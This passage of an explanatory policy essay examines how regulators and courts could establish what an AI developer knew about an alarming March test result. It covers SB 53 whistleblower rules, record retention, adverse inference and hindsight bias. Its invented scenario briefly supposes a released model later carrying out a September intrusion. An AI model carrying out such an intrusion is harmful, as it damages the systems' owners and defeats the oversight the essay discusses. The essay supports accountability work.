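Bonta wrote in his newsletter of 22 November that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This is stronger than the complaint's "ignored or missed", because it suggests that someone saw the warnings, which the complaint's wording leaves open. The newsletter is not a court filing and adds no evidence. Neither the newsletter nor the earlier coverage reports a ruling or a formal answer from OpenAI in court.

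### Whistleblowers

Staff may be the only people who can point investigators to a missing result. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The developer may not use a contract to prevent these reports.

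The engineer in the invented example probably qualifies if she tests models for dangerous abilities as part of her job, but probably not if she works on the user interface and ran the March test out of curiosity. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reasonably believed she was reporting a violation of the law. A misleading transparency report could be a violation, but an alarming test result that nobody has yet misrepresented might not be. SB 53's list of recipients also does not include journalists, so it would not cover someone who told only Axios.

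SB 53 can also help establish when directors learned of a hazard. At least once a quarter, large developers must share reports from their anonymous internal channel, and the company's responses, with all officers and directors except those a report accuses of wrongdoing. If the engineer used the channel on 4 March, the minutes of the next quarterly briefing would be good evidence that the directors had heard about the result. But that briefing might not happen until early June, after the developer had signed its safety case and received its licence. A shorter deadline for reports that contradict a planned safety claim would close that gap.

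In the EU, the general directive on protecting whistleblowers has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026.

Employees may stay silent even when the law protects whistleblowers. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, according to KPBS, but no court has yet tested that allegation. Whistleblowers can also be mistaken or hold a grudge. Regulators should respond to a report by requesting the underlying records, which can confirm or refute it.

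### Missing and destroyed records

A developer can lawfully lose evidence that no rule requires it to keep. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish, but this duty does not cover every raw test log. The EU AI Act will be stricter for high-risk systems. Providers will have to keep a technical file, including test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people, for ten years after putting the system on the market. But a provider might argue that an unplanned test like the one in March was not part of its official testing and did not belong in the file.

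American courts also require companies to preserve evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If the developer automatically deletes test logs after 90 days, the March log would be deleted on 1 June, the day the regulator granted the licence. Nobody was expecting a lawsuit then, so a court would probably not punish the deletion. If the log had survived until the intrusion on 1 September and someone had deleted it the next day, the developer would find the deletion much harder to justify.

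When a party destroys evidence, a court can draw an *adverse inference*, concluding that the evidence would have hurt that party. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits this for electronic records. A judge may tell jurors to assume that a lost file was unfavourable only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of it. If the party was merely careless, the judge can order only what is necessary to repair the harm, such as letting the opponent present evidence about the loss. In California's state courts, jurors may take a party's wilful suppression of evidence into account.

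A technology company can lose such evidence, as Google did with its internal chats. Many disappeared after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to employees even after its duty to preserve evidence had begun. In a lawsuit by the game developer Epic over Google's app store, Judge James Donato allowed jurors to infer that the lost chats would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury found against Google in December 2023, but nobody can tell how much the missing chats influenced the verdict.

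An adverse inference may not show who knew of a result, or when. A court might infer from a deleted March log that the model had succeeded, but it would need more evidence to conclude that the head of safety had read the log by 1 May. The claimant also has to show that the log existed. A numbered register would make that easy, because the log's entry would remain after the log was deleted.

### Judging the March result after September

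Anyone who judges the March result after the intrusion knows what happened next, and may find the warning clearer than it was. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked participants about a city that could pay for a precaution at a drawbridge to reduce the risk of a flood. The participants fell into three groups:

- The first group decided, before any flood, whether the city should take the precaution.
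- The second group learned that the city had not taken it and that a flood had followed, and decided whether the city had been negligent.
- The third group did the same as the second, but also received an instruction designed to counteract hindsight.

All three groups received the same background evidence and the same rule, that the precaution was justified if the chance of a flood was greater than 10%. In the first group, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of the second group thought it had been negligent not to. People who knew about the flood also gave it a higher probability. The instruction given to the third group made no significant difference.

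The experiment was about whether a risk justified a precaution, not whether someone knew a fact, so it is most relevant to disputes over constructive knowledge, such as whether a reasonable developer would have searched the shared folder or taken four successes in 20 runs seriously. It is less relevant to whether the head of safety opened the file, which an access record can answer. Hindsight could still affect how a court interprets ambiguous evidence, such as a joke in a chat or a disputed conversation in a corridor. It is also a reason to be cautious about California's claim, made four months after the Hugging Face attack, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

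One experiment with a flood does not show how large the effect would be in an AI case, and experienced judges may sometimes resist it. For *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich asked about 900 American judges whether the police had enough evidence for a search. Knowing what the search had uncovered did not significantly change the judges' rulings. Judges answer that legal question often and have many precedents to guide them, but they have almost no precedents on what a developer should conclude from an alarming test result.

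Since a warning about hindsight did not work in the flood experiment, a regulator should try to keep the outcome from the people who assess the evidence. It could give independent experts the March file and nine similar files from models that caused no known harm, and ask them which results should have delayed a release, without telling them which model had carried out an intrusion. If most of them picked the March file, the regulator would have good evidence that its importance was clear on 1 May. If they picked it no more often than the others, the developer could fairly argue that the result looks alarming only because of what happened in September.
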